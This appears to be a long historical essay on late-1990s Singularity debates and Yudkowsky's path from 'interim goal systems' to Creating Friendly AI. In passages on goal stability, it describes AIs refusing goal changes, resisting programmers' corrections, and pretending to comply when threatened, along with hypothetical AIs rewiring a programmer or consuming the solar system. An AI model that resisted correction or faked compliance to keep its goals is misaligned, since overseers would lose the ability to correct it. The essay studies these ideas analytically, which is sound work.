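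Vinge also said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He imagined a superhuman being with a conscious mind no deeper than a person's but extraordinarily good intuition. It would unconsciously coordinate far more information than any human brain does. He thought this "fairly imaginable", since much of what goes on in our own minds is also unconscious.

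Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to analyse the world after the Singularity. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if there was a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so". Speculation can save lives only if some guesses are better than others and people can tell which, so his answer is compatible with the mild claim but not with the strong one. It is also odd that he limited the point to a soft takeoff. On Bostrom's account, the builders influence a machine's values when they create it, so they would need their best guesses beforehand however fast the takeoff was.

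Vinge attached an example of such speculation, a short essay he had written for a 1996 science-fiction convention. He called the world after superintelligence "beyond human knowing" in one sense, because its major players would be like gods compared with us, but he then described it. People fear that world, he wrote, because they reason from the way humans treat animals. He preferred to compare it with bacteria, which pass genes between very different types, so that the losers of a competition often contribute to later solutions. He also compared it with business corporations, which merge and split while their knowledge survives. He thought a worldwide network of superhuman minds might work the same way, and that such a world need not be cruel.

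In 1993 Vinge had used the animal comparison to suggest how badly machines might treat people. The essay reaches a much more hopeful conclusion from a different comparison, and he had no method for deciding between them. The lack of a method is a better reason to doubt his forecasts than any general limit on human understanding, though further work might supply one. Even the hopeful comparison is more about how superhuman minds would treat one another than about how they would treat ordinary people.

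The exchange produced some agreement. Hanson wrote on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". Nine days later Vinge added that his two points left the form of the later world entirely open. Hanson then stopped trying to keep the discussion to Vinge's concept, because by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. But according to Brand's *Vernor Vinge*, a summary of a later talk, Vinge still expected a transformation whose other side is unknowable.

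The mild claim hardly conflicts with Bostrom's argument. Vinge was comparing how well people understand different kinds of progress, while Bostrom was asking whether people can anticipate any consequences of what they do now. Even if progress became much harder to understand, people might still be able to say that one kind of machine would be more dangerous than another.

### Whether ignorance of the details removes every reason to act

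Bostrom's conditional, that radical scepticism about the later world would leave nobody a reason to try to improve it, can be checked with a little arithmetic. Suppose someone must choose between two actions, A and B, and cares only about whether the world after the Singularity is good or bad. Let V be how much better the good outcome is. The reason to choose A over B is then

[P(good if A) − P(good if B)] × V.

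The radical sceptic holds that, for any two actions, nobody can have grounds for thinking the difference in brackets is anything but zero. The product is then zero however large V is, so Bostrom's conditional holds for this kind of scepticism. Raising the stakes doesn't help, which is a difficulty for a later argument in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. It argues that unpredictability is compatible with urgency, because we can expect profound changes without knowing what they will be. This is true, but if profound change is all anyone can expect, it gives no reason to do A rather than B.

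Ignorance of the details, however, doesn't make the difference in brackets zero. Suppose a good outcome has a 20 per cent chance if developers ignore a machine's values and a 25 per cent chance if they work on them carefully. Somebody who knew only this would not know what the machine would invent, and would expect things to go badly either way, but would still have a strong reason to do the work. Similarly, parents who teach a child to be honest cannot foresee the situations in which the adult will need it. As Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out, it may also be possible to expect a particular result from an agent without being able to predict its next action.

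To be useful for planning, Nielsen's definition of prediction must therefore require both that some futures are more probable than others and that their probabilities depend on what people do.

Even the radical sceptic would have some reasons to act, because some of what is at stake comes before the Singularity. In his reply to Anders Sandberg, a researcher on transhumanist questions, Vinge imagined two states racing to build the first military superintelligence and taking growing risks in the final hours. A sceptic could want to prevent a war between them because it would come before the Singularity. Bostrom's wording allows for this, as he referred only to making the Singularity happen in a desirable way.

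The distinction between knowledge that people lack and knowledge that they cannot have matters most for research. When Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche, his position was roughly that people knew their choices would affect the outcome but not which choices were better. People in that position have no reason yet to favor a particular choice, but they do have a reason to study the problem. If they could never learn which choices were better, studying it would be pointless too.

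Sandberg worried that people would stop studying the future if they thought it was unknowable. His own comment in the dispute was about how evenly new technology would spread, but Hanson and the writer Damien Broderick both quoted an earlier remark in which he distinguished several ideas of the Singularity. One was a "prediction horizon", beyond which things become too strange for us to predict or understand much. Another was a "Transcension", in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous idea because many discussions of it stop at the statement that nobody can predict anything. He compared this to believers who end an inquiry by saying that something is the will of God. He also thought the idea made people feel helpless.

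These objections are about the effects of a belief, which can be bad even if the belief is true. But they still matter somewhat to anyone who is unsure whether it is true. People who study the later world will waste some effort if it can't be known, but if it can be known and they don't study it, they may lose their only chance to influence it. Broderick made a similar point when he wrote that people who postpone the analysis because it seems frightening or silly will lose the chance to keep control.

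Some of the commentators proposed research. Mitchell Porter suggested listing every assumption on which scenarios of the Singularity differ and making each one an axis of a large table, whose empty cells would be scenarios nobody had yet thought through. Vinge liked the idea and thought people could use scenarios to learn which warning signs to look for and which strategies were safest. Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist, believed in a horizon beyond which human concepts fail, but thought people had a duty to build the tools for the future they wanted. He hoped for a society of many independent minds with safeguards and no central control, and recommended research on contracts, secure communication and systems of interacting agents. He planned to influence the rules under which superhuman minds would deal with one another, whereas Bostrom's argument was about the values of whichever mind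 came to dominate.

Both proposals assume that what people set up at the beginning will last. Chislenko's rules would have to bind agents far more capable than the people who wrote them. Bostrom needed a superintelligence to keep the values it started with, and he wrote in a parenthesis that "of course" it would not change its most fundamental ones. Yudkowsky, in his comment for the same symposium, warned programmers against giving an AI such goals.

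## How Yudkowsky moved from rejecting human goals for AI to designing them, 1996 to 2001

In 1998, Yudkowsky warned programmers against giving an AI fundamental goals, applying a view of superhuman minds he had formed at seventeen. In November 1996 he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the Extropians mailing list. He described it in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

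The young Yudkowsky wanted to hurry towards the Singularity even though nobody could say anything about it. He thought that superhuman minds would work out for themselves what was worth doing, and that people only had to create them in time. Bostrom would argue two years later that ignorance about the Singularity leaves people with no reason to try to make it happen in a desirable way, but Yudkowsky had no wish to steer it.

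### The argument with Sullivan

Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, objected eleven days after the announcement. Yudkowsky had written that the "Powers", a word from Vinge's fiction for superhuman beings, were beyond our ability to comprehend. Sullivan (1996) disagreed in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*. He argued that people, or many of them, seem able to act as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. A Power might think faster or hold more in mind at once, but Sullivan compared this to the difference between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he thought only faith could support the belief that another such difference exists above the human level.

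Yudkowsky answered the next day by describing someone who has lost their visual cortex and can no longer picture a two-dimensional space or even remember seeing. That person could understand an Escher picture only intellectually, by working out how each part constrains the others. People might similarly need billions of lifetimes to trace something that a Power had invented offhand.

Three days later Yudkowsky proposed a mechanism he called a "Perceptual Transcend", in which the complicated structures of one generation's thought become the simple elements of the next. A mind changed in this way would take in the whole of human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. Human brains could simulate its thoughts only through billions of years of labour, so he considered the possibility irrelevant in practice. He added that he had come up with the idea in about thirty seconds and that the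 Powers could probably do better.

Sullivan took this as a concession, arguing that a dog's mind could run for a billion years without reaching human thought, whereas people could simulate a Power, however slowly. Sullivan thought people could not invent what a Power invented, at least not in any reasonable time, but could understand it.

The two men meant different things by "understanding". A clerk who carried out a chess program by hand, one instruction at a time, would reproduce every move without necessarily knowing why the program had sacrificed a knight. Even if the clerk eventually worked out the reason, the game would have ended long before, so Sullivan's argument, like Hanson's, does little to help a planner. But Yudkowsky's replies were all about following a Power's thoughts, and they don't show that people would be unable to predict what it would do to them. In the same message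 as the Perceptual Transcend, he confidently predicted that the Powers "will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

### Two barriers to understanding

Yudkowsky (1998) returned to the dispute in *Singularity Analysis*, a response to Hanson's 1998 symposium that ran past the symposium's word limit. He distinguished two barriers to understanding the Singularity, which he called complexity and simplicity.

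The complexity barrier consists of processes that a human brain cannot represent. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a computation whose output no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10^18) internal states could produce. A person with unlimited time and paper could simulate it step by step. But he put the number of connections in a human brain at 10^14, far too few to represent the whole computation's behaviour, so the person would understand only small local pieces of it.

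He doubted that the Singularity would involve anything so large, and relied more on a second version of the argument. An intelligent enough mind could write a short program so dense that people could read every line and still not understand what it did, because too many properties interacted on too many levels. Someone could train a dog to push a Turing machine's symbols around, but the dog would not understand the computation.

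The quintillion-state example shows only that some processes are too large for a person to predict in every detail. It leaves open how much a person could say about them in outline. A machine that prints a long enough list of random digits also needs an enormous number of states, because nothing much shorter than the list will reproduce it, yet anyone can understand what the machine does. Yudkowsky partly conceded this. He asked whether the behaviour people could observe from outside would be just as dense or would follow "a few simple rules that anyone can understand", and said he might bet on the simple rules, since the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to have yes-or-no answers.

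Yudkowsky argued that the simplicity barrier arises because the causes that shaped human life disappear. People imagine the Singularity as altering their world because they usually alter things and rarely rebuild them. Even a programmer revising a large program keeps most of the old code. But programmers throw away more as they gain control and understand the problem better, and Yudkowsky had sometimes deleted an entire program after an insight. A superintelligence would not get bored or run short of time, so it would have no reason to keep a feature it would not have invented anyway. Anyone who argues that something will survive the Singularity must therefore be able to justify it to an AI that starts with no assumptions.

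Yudkowsky expected three foundations of ordinary life to disappear, and everything that rested on them to "evaporate". Evolution would give way to superintelligent design. Large-scale physics would be replaced because he thought it wasteful. A basketball in flight uses septillions of particles to compute one simple curve, when each particle could be part of a computer. Game theory, the logic of dealing with competitors, underlies the social emotions and most of human society, but it might no longer apply if there were only one agent or no scarcity.

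This argument works well against stories in which superhuman beings hold elections or run trading empires. But it gives little support to the claim that we can't predict anything about a superintelligence, because the argument itself consists of forecasts, which depend on what the superintelligence wants. A superintelligence that wanted computation would have a reason to turn a basketball into a better computer, but one that valued ball games would have no reason to change it. Yudkowsky was able to call it wishful thinking to suppose that the process would tend to preserve existing structures because he had already decided that no merely human preference would survive in a superintelligence.

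Yudkowsky ended by repeating that the Singularity is beyond our comprehension, but he first limited the claim to its "internal processes if not necessarily the external goals". The same essay lists sixteen reasons superintelligences might leave a recognisable human world behind and rates most of them between "moderate probability" and "not plausible". By 1998 he no longer treated discussion of life after the Singularity as futile.

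### Why he expected imposed goals to dissolve

Yudkowsky's views about goals began with an observation he put to Sullivan in 1996, that people want most things for the sake of something else. Someone might cross the room to get a tissue, for example, but would have no reason to if one were already within reach. He thought a mind that kept questioning its goals in this way must eventually reach either a goal that justifies itself or one that merely happens to be there. He placed the desires that evolution gave people in the second group. A self-justifying goal, if one existed, would hold for every mind, much as a truth does, and a superintelligence would be the most likely to find it.

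Yudkowsky drew the practical conclusion in "Coding a Transhuman AI", his design for a seed AI. The list of contents he posted to the mailing list includes a section titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws" (Yudkowsky, 1998, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*). When Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, suggested telling the AI to choose whatever best served its own long-term rational self-interest, Yudkowsky rejected this as firmly as he would have rejected an order to serve people. He considered a goal a "coercion" if the AI could not arrive at it by pure logic. Lorrey protested that the AI must have at least one primary goal, and Yudkowsky answered that the programmer did not have to force one on it.

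*Singularity Analysis* gives the fullest explanation of why coercions would fail. A seed AI changes its own architecture many times, and at each stage its goals have to fit with its other beliefs. Those beliefs help sustain a goal that has reasons behind it, but if an arbitrary goal fades out at even one stage, nothing the AI knows will bring it back. "Truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies," Yudkowsky wrote, "and questions of morality are questions of truth."

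Yudkowsky could not say exactly when the logical goals would become certain to win, but he gave an 85 per cent chance that such a point exists, at least for any seed AI that humans could design. Even if there were no such point, he thought the logical goals were nearly certain to win. In his comment for the same symposium, Bostrom said the opposite, that "of course" a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values.

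Each man seems to have been right about a different kind of machine. An AI that discards every goal it cannot justify will discard a goal that its programmers simply typed in. But an AI that judges each proposed change by its present goals will keep them, because an AI whose goal is to produce joy can predict that dropping this goal would lead to less joy. Intelligence alone does not determine which kind of machine someone builds. Yudkowsky assumed the first because he thought of a supergoal as a kind of belief, which a rational mind should give up when it has no support.

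He also appealed to human history, in which slightly more intelligent people have often replaced evolution's goals with their own. This is weaker evidence than he thought. Sex evolved to be pleasant because that led people to reproduce. People who use contraception avoid reproducing, but usually to satisfy other evolved desires, such as those for pleasure, rest or their neighbours' respect, and not because they have reasoned their way to a goal that would bind every mind.

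Damien Broderick raised a different difficulty, which Yudkowsky quoted on the mailing list in September 1998. He asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary or illogical. Yudkowsky replied that it would be suicidal to throw in all the coercions one wanted on the ground that nobody can really know anything. This was a fair reply to somebody who recommended coercions, but it did not answer Broderick's question. If superhuman thought is beyond human comprehension, people have little basis for predicting that it will reject their goals, yet Yudkowsky put the probability at 85 per cent or better.

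### The interim goal system

The "interim goal system" was his answer to Lorrey's question of how an AI could have any goal at all if nobody gave it one. The reasoning behind it, which *Singularity Analysis* mentions briefly, appears in full in Yudkowsky's later essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), where he reconstructed his argument of 1997 from memory. Let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and V(A) the value that action A would then have. If nothing is better than anything else, every action is worth zero. The case for choosing A over B is therefore

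p × [V(A) − V(B)] + (1 − p) × 0.

The value of p changes the size of this sum but never its sign. An AI that assigns any nonzero probability to real value existing can therefore ignore the possibility that there is none, and act as if some unknown goal were correct. It then looks for actions that would help achieve that goal, whatever it turns out to be. The obvious ones are to become more intelligent and to find out what the goal is. Yudkowsky thought that people were in the same position, and that their best interim action was to create a superintelligence.

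In his comment for Hanson's symposium, Yudkowsky also presented an interim goal system as the safer design. If a programmer tells an AI to serve humans, its understanding of "serve" or "humans" may drift as it rewrites itself, and it will keep pursuing the distorted goal. With an interim goal system, he expected an AI whose reasoning went wrong to lose the reasons for its goals and stop. *Singularity Analysis* adds that a superintelligence would also stop if it became certain that every goal was worthless.

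But the cancellation works for every p above zero. An AI that became 99.9 per cent sure that nothing matters would still act exactly as before, and only complete certainty would stop it. Until then it would keep accumulating whatever is useful for goals in general, which presumably includes the matter people are made of.

The argument also needs a premise about V, because creating a superintelligence is the right interim action only if the superintelligence would tend to promote real value once it had found it. Yudkowsky thought it would, because he assumed that any mind that recognised what it ought to do would be moved to do it. Sullivan had questioned this in December 1996, asking how Yudkowsky could not know what the Meaning of Life was and still assume that a Power that found it would be ethical. Yudkowsky had also said that if human lives had no objective meaning, then, "ethically speaking",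 he didn't care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms, to which Sullivan replied, "I care." Yudkowsky's calculation gave no weight to what Sullivan cared about in the case where nothing was objectively valuable. Yudkowsky took no account of this objection at the time, but a very similar thought began to change his mind in 2000.

### Speed as the only strategy

By September 1998 Yudkowsky no longer believed that ethical Powers would necessarily be good for people. In *Singularity Analysis* he reduced humanity's prospects to three questions: whether superintelligences would still need resources such as atoms, whether they would value humans, and, if they did, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and said that they changed every month. He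 concluded that he had no idea what the answers were and did not need to know.

Yudkowsky (1998) explained why in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to the mailing list in the same month. He wrote that he had got large parts of "Staring into the Singularity" wrong, especially his confidence that he would survive and become a Power. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but thought they might take humanity apart just because it was efficient. He said his commitment to the Singularity would be much the same if the chances of the various outcomes were anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent. He argued that every generation dies, that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and that it might not be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater.

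In that frame of mind, research on how to make human survival more likely would have seemed pointless, because the Powers would be right whether or not they chose to spare people. Uncertainty about what lay beyond the Singularity gave Yudkowsky no reason for caution, since he had left that question to the Powers. People could still affect whether the Powers came into existence before something else destroyed humanity, so he concentrated on speed.

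He also expected the last stage to go very quickly. The philosopher Max More doubted that human-level AI would soon lead to anything much more intelligent, since people have had human-level intelligence for a long time without creating anything smarter. Yudkowsky called this the best objection in the symposium. He replied that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human, because it would combine those abilities with a computer's speed and accuracy. He compared it to a chess champion who could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves examined in a fraction of a second.

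His model of the process has three quantities. Power is the computing capacity available to the AI, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power, and intelligence is what lets it rewrite its own code to become more efficient. If each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large, the process runs away. If the gains shrink, the AI reaches a bottleneck. Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to come well below the human level, before the AI understood its own architecture, and to end in "a sharp snap upwards" that passed the human level without stopping. He granted that More could be right and that an AI might stay at the human level for a while, but for no more than about ten years.

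This would be a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky was recommending one in 1999, though it would alarm someone worried about the AI's goals. When another subscriber to the list spoke of a period of turmoil around the Singularity, Yudkowsky replied that everything would be over before anyone had time to panic, given a planetary computer network, some open-source seed AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory connected to the internet.

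### First precautions, 1999

Earlier that year, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) had compared two imaginary AIs, one designed by Bostrom and one by himself. Bostrom's AI started with the goal "maximize joy", with no justification attached, while Yudkowsky's started with an interim goal system. Both had precautions such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans". The two would make the same choices at first, but then each would redesign its goal system. Yudkowsky thought this was a likely early step because he had realised that day that his own design for the goal system was clumsy.

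Yudkowsky argued that his own AI could reconstruct its goals in the new system from the knowledge and reasoning that had produced them. He thought Bostrom's AI might treat its starting goal as a leftover from the old, flawed design and drop it, or keep running an inferior goal system to preserve that goal. He admitted that if either designer had done his job, the AI would have "screamed for advice" before changing its goals.

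Bostrom's AI loses its goal by accident when the goal is translated from one program to another, whereas the AI in *Singularity Analysis* sees through its goal and adopts a truer one. Such an accident could happen whether or not morality is objective, and engineers can guard against it by storing the goal's reasons in several places or having someone check the translation. On 24 March 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he had decoupled interim goal systems from the concept of objective morality. The AI now needed to assume only that one option in any choice was "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI" if they wished.

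The next day he quoted a draft of further precautions for an AI that was still fallible. One was that a human should review any change to the goal system, because a small error could grow once the AI no longer wanted to reverse it. Another was that the AI should keep all the precautions "forever, or as long as you can", which Yudkowsky conceded came perilously close to an absolute command. He justified it by the harm a mistaken exception would do, but he expected even this justification to stop applying once the AI was superintelligent and no longer fallible in that way. By 1999, then, he was designing safeguards for the AI's behaviour on the way to superintelligence, but still none for afterwards.

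### What the texts of 2000 and 2001 show

Yudkowsky's change of position is hard to date because he did not announce it in anything he published in 2000, and he later revised some of the relevant texts.

In March 2000, *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, printed a letter from Yudkowsky. A columnist had defined the Singularity by the rapid pace of technical change, and Yudkowsky replied that the word refers to the arrival of minds more intelligent than people, "and the breakdown of our predictions as a result". He was still using Vinge's definition a few months before he co-founded the Singularity Institute. He reposted the letter to the mailing list, uncorrected, on 30 July 2001, six weeks after *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. This is only weak evidence of what he then believed, because he was explaining the history of a word, but he evidently saw no need to give up the definition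 in order to design goals.

*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 and 2000, still follows the earlier strategy. He planned to let the finished seed AI "decide what to do next", and he defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. He wanted an open-source project and a new AI industry to get there as fast as the World Wide Web had grown. He was prepared to move the project to Australia, or if necessary China, if American regulation became too inconvenient. In a note added after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he called much of this obsolete and said that a private research team would design the seed AI instead. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make the project cheaper, and did not mention safety.

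The change is clearest in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a manifesto for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. It is dated 1 January 2000, but Yudkowsky revised it on 19 April 2001, and different passages seem to come from different times. One refers to "the creation of the Singularity Institute" as a future event, which suggests that he wrote it before or around July 2000. The passages about Friendly AI are probably later, but cannot be later than April 2001.

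In one of these he recalled having been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, and that this would mean kindness and love. He now marked the first belief "probably true" and the second "unknown", and wrote that "with the invention of Friendly AI, things have gotten a bit more complicated". He hoped for what he called Apotheosis, a future of endless growth for every human being, but refused to hope for it if it conflicted with the ultimate good. If there was no ultimate good, "no truly objective formulation of morality", Apotheosis was the meaning he would choose. In 1998 he had given that possibility no weight in his calculations.

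The *Principles* keep most of the old strategy. They maintain that humanity's best chance of survival is to create the Singularity as fast as possible, since somebody will eventually make either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and an intelligence can at least have a conscience. They oppose any attempt to stop the development of a dangerous technology, even nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky expected to lead to a planetwide war. He did favour limiting the spread of such technologies, as with nuclear weapons. The *Principles* even suggest that if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, people might reasonably share the goal of creating one, because dying in the creation of something better is less pointless than dying of old age.

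The argument from human ignorance also appears there, but with a new conclusion. Yudkowsky quoted the passage from Vinge that had first impressed him and asked whether a dog could have understood an ape, or a hunter-gatherer could have predicted Socrates. Each earlier stage would have got the important questions wrong, and he saw no reason to think his own time was an exception. He believed there were at least as many fundamental arguments left to discover as he had already found. He wrote that Friendly AI therefore emphasised equalling or exceeding human ability in philosophy, "not just specifying some particular brand of altruism". In 1996 he had used the limits of human understanding as a reason to leave the goals to the AI. By April 2001 he thought these limits meant that whoever designed the goals had to allow for their own mistakes, which ruled out an AI that permanently kept the moral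 opinions of 2001.

### The reasons he gave in 2008

Yudkowsky explained the change in a series of blog posts in September 2008. They are the main source for his motives, but he wrote them seven or eight years after the events, when he thought his earlier self had been badly mistaken. In one post, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he said that he could not stand to read his old writing, that people who had been present had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events or even their years. A commenter under the post remembered much of the change happening about a year earlier than he said.

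By his own account in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky began to change his mind in 2000, when he considered that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He could answer from his premises that if nothing is right, then respecting their preference isn't right either. But he noticed that such people would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that did respect it. This conflict would exist in the present, whatever the truth about morality, and if life did have meaning, it could delay the superintelligence. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and would presumably rather not die in either case. Yudkowsky did not want to take money from somebody who might regret giving it.

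Yudkowsky therefore set out to specify a fallback morality in case superintelligences did not derive their own motives from pure logic. He saw this as fixing a minor flaw in an otherwise sound theory. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that in 2001 he still considered Friendly AI a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that life turned out to be meaningless.

Yudkowsky began to count a possibility he had previously canceled out of his reasoning, because other people cared about it and he needed their cooperation. Sullivan had made much the same point in 1996, but Sullivan was not funding the work. Yudkowsky still believed in objective morality, and no new evidence had persuaded him that a superintelligence would lack morals.

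By Yudkowsky's account, the fallback plan made him think technically for the first time about how to put a morality into a machine, because he had always left the difficult part to the superintelligence. Once he tried, morality began to seem less mysterious to him. The fallback also made it easier to doubt the main plan. As long as everything depended on superintelligences discovering the right goal, he could not admit that they might fail without admitting that he had no plan. With a second plan, he could allow a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and then 20 per cent. In 2008 he criticised himself for retreating so gradually and repairing a strategy that he should have reconsidered from the beginning. He gave up the open-source project but still wanted the Institute to start programming as soon as it had the money.

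Yudkowsky's later posts do not always match his older texts. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* says that his strategies up to 2000 assumed that any movement towards superintelligence was a pure good "without a hint of danger". But in 1998 he had written that superintelligences might well kill everyone, and had called it "incredibly dangerous" to program goals into an AI. He then lacked a reason to count those deaths against the project if a superintelligence judged them to be right.

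*My Naturalistic Awakening* dates the complete break to some time after 2002. While working on a science-fiction story, Yudkowsky had begun to think of intelligence as a physical process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and he saw that such a process could steer towards any outcome. He concluded that the interim goal system would have wiped out the human species for no purpose and filled the part of the universe it could reach with general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

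When Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, he still half believed that an AI might not need designed goals. By his own account, he recommended Friendly AI "just to be sure", because he did not know whether a superintelligence could really spend its existence on something worthless. He also had to answer his own 1998 objection that a goal based only on a programmer's decision would not survive the AI's first thorough redesign of itself.

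## How Creating Friendly AI meant to carry goals through self-improvement

In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design, Yudkowsky answered his 1998 objection by rethinking how an AI would judge a proposed change to its goals. The AI would predict what the change would lead to and judge the result by the goals it already had. He no longer imagined it dropping every goal that lacked a logical justification.

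### Why an agent would keep its goals

Goal stability means that an agent's goals stay the same in content through changes to its own design. The argument for expecting it runs as follows:

1. An agent with goals chooses an action by predicting the results and comparing how well they would serve those goals.
2. For an AI that can rewrite itself, changing its goals is one more action to take or reject.
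3. A version of the AI with different goals would pursue those instead, and would usually do less for the present goals than an unchanged version would.
4. When the AI compares the two futures, it has only its present goals to judge them by, so it will usually reject the change.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI with three goals whose programmers want to delete the third. If the AI agrees, its future self will work towards only two of them, and probably nobody will look after the third. If it refuses, its future self will work towards all three, which is better by its present goals, so it refuses. It would reason the same way about a rewrite that was its own idea. An AI that cares about people can predict that an indifferent AI would do less for them, so it has a reason not to become indifferent.

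In symbols, let U measure how well an outcome serves the AI's present goals. The AI makes a change c to itself only if

E[U | c] > E[U | no change],

where E stands for the expected value. The same U appears on both sides. A more intelligent AI can estimate the two sides more accurately, but this gives it no reason to replace U with something else. Bostrom had relied on this conclusion in 1998 without spelling out the reasoning.

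Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, restated the argument in economic terms. He expected self-improving systems to express their goals as utility functions, which score each outcome by how desirable it is. He thought almost all such systems would then try to protect these functions from modification, though some exceptional ones would want to modify their own. He called the tendency to protect them a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

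Yudkowsky had also noted exceptions. An AI that faces destruction unless it gives up a goal might serve that goal best by complying, or by pretending to comply. An AI that can achieve its goal once and for all has no reason to preserve anything afterwards. He also distinguished preserving a goal from surviving. An AI has reason to ensure that the future contains a capable agent with its goals, but that agent could be an alien with the same goals rather than the AI itself.

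The argument covers only changes that an AI makes knowingly and whose effects it predicts correctly. A bug or a stray particle of radiation could alter a goal without any decision by the AI. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to be designed so that it would rebuild any important feature it lost. In his example, someone replaces the AI's fast sorting algorithm with a slow one and erases its memory of the original. The AI will eventually find a fast one again, because it still wants its programs to run quickly. But if a programmer writes special code to make the AI believe that the sky is green, the belief will last only until the AI can examine its own beliefs and notice the anomaly. He expected the same to happen to rules imposed from outside, such as Asimov's, and wrote that "you cannot coerce a self-modifying AI."

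The comparison with sorting works for subgoals but not for the final goal. The AI restores the fast algorithm because doing so serves a goal it still has. If someone erased all its concern for people, it would have no reason to restore that concern. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not offer a chain of reasoning that would make an arbitrary mind Friendly. He hoped that an AI in this state would lose all its preferences and shut down in an orderly way, because its programmers had prepared it to.

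Goal stability can also preserve mistakes. The AI with three goals would refuse to delete the third even if the programmers had added it by accident. Yudkowsky therefore listed "preserving the current supergoal content" among the tendencies that designers should avoid. He wanted an AI that would stay benevolent while letting its programmers correct its idea of what benevolence requires, and that would later correct that idea itself.

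### Self-improvement as a means to something else

The design starts from the difference between a supergoal, which the AI wants for its own sake, and a subgoal, which the AI wants only because it expects the subgoal to serve a supergoal. Friendliness is the only supergoal, so the AI values everything else by how well it predicts that thing will serve Friendliness. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, doing A is worth 14.81 points more than not doing it, and event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A. E is therefore worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29 points. If the AI learns something that reduces the value of A to 10.06, the value of E falls to 8.35. A subgoal here is a belief that one thing leads to another, so the AI drops the subgoal when it stops believing this.

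Creating Friendly AI treats self-improvement as a subgoal. The AI pursues it because it expects a more capable AI to do more good if it is still Friendly. The AI would therefore have no reason to want an upgrade that seemed likely to make it less Friendly, however much intelligence the upgrade added. Yudkowsky warned programmers against making improvement a second supergoal, even if they wanted the AI to concentrate on long-term improvement. They wanted the AI to improve because a better AI would help people, and they should give it the same reason.

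*Creating Friendly AI* illustrated the danger with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture. An AI that wanted a proof for its own sake might turn the whole solar system into computers to search for one, killing everybody. The programmers would have wanted the proof so that people could read it, but the AI would have only the goal of finding it, without that reason. Adding rules against particular disasters would not supply the reason.

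Yudkowsky said comparatively little about what Friendliness consists of, which he considered the smaller part of the problem. His working assumption was that a Friendly AI avoids causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, and tries to fulfil people's requests. He distinguished building an AI that makes a given decision correctly from building one that can learn to make such decisions, and thought that researchers would have to solve both problems in some form to build any advanced AI. Only a third task, making the AI *want* to learn, was specific to Friendly AI. He spent most of the design on it because he thought the programmers would almost certainly make errors.

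### Treating the written goal as a hypothesis

Yudkowsky explained the need for this part of the design with four versions of one story. A programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, meaning its makers, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of him. He protests that he meant something else. In the first version, the AI understands him but sees that changing its goal would mean fewer copies, so it carries on. In the second, the programmers have added a higher goal, to make the programmer satisfied with the AI's goals, and the AI decides that the surest way to satisfy him is to rewire his brain.

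The third AI treats the original instruction as evidence of what a sane programmer would want, and it accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the American Midwest during the conversation. The fourth has also practised on earlier mistakes. It asks before acting because it has learned that a ten-second delay does little harm if it is right and may prevent a great deal of harm if it is wrong.

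In the story, the programmers have rebuilt the third AI with causal validity semantics, a mechanism that lets an AI question the process that produced its goals. It includes a simpler mechanism, external reference semantics, by which the AI treats its written goal as a description that could be wrong. To explain the simpler one, Yudkowsky compared three ways in which an AI might represent its purpose:

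- **"Achieve whatever my concept of Friendliness contains."** The AI can succeed by replacing the contents of the concept with something easier.
- **"Achieve this list of things."** The AI has no reason to tamper with the list, but it will also resist anyone who tries to correct it.
- **"Achieve Friendliness, of which this list is my best description so far."** Tampering with the list would not change what Friendliness is, and a correction may bring the list closer to it.

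An AI could change the colour stored in its concept of the sky from blue to green, but it would know that the sky itself had stayed the same. Yudkowsky wanted it to think about its goal the same way, treating the programmers' statements as evidence about the goal.

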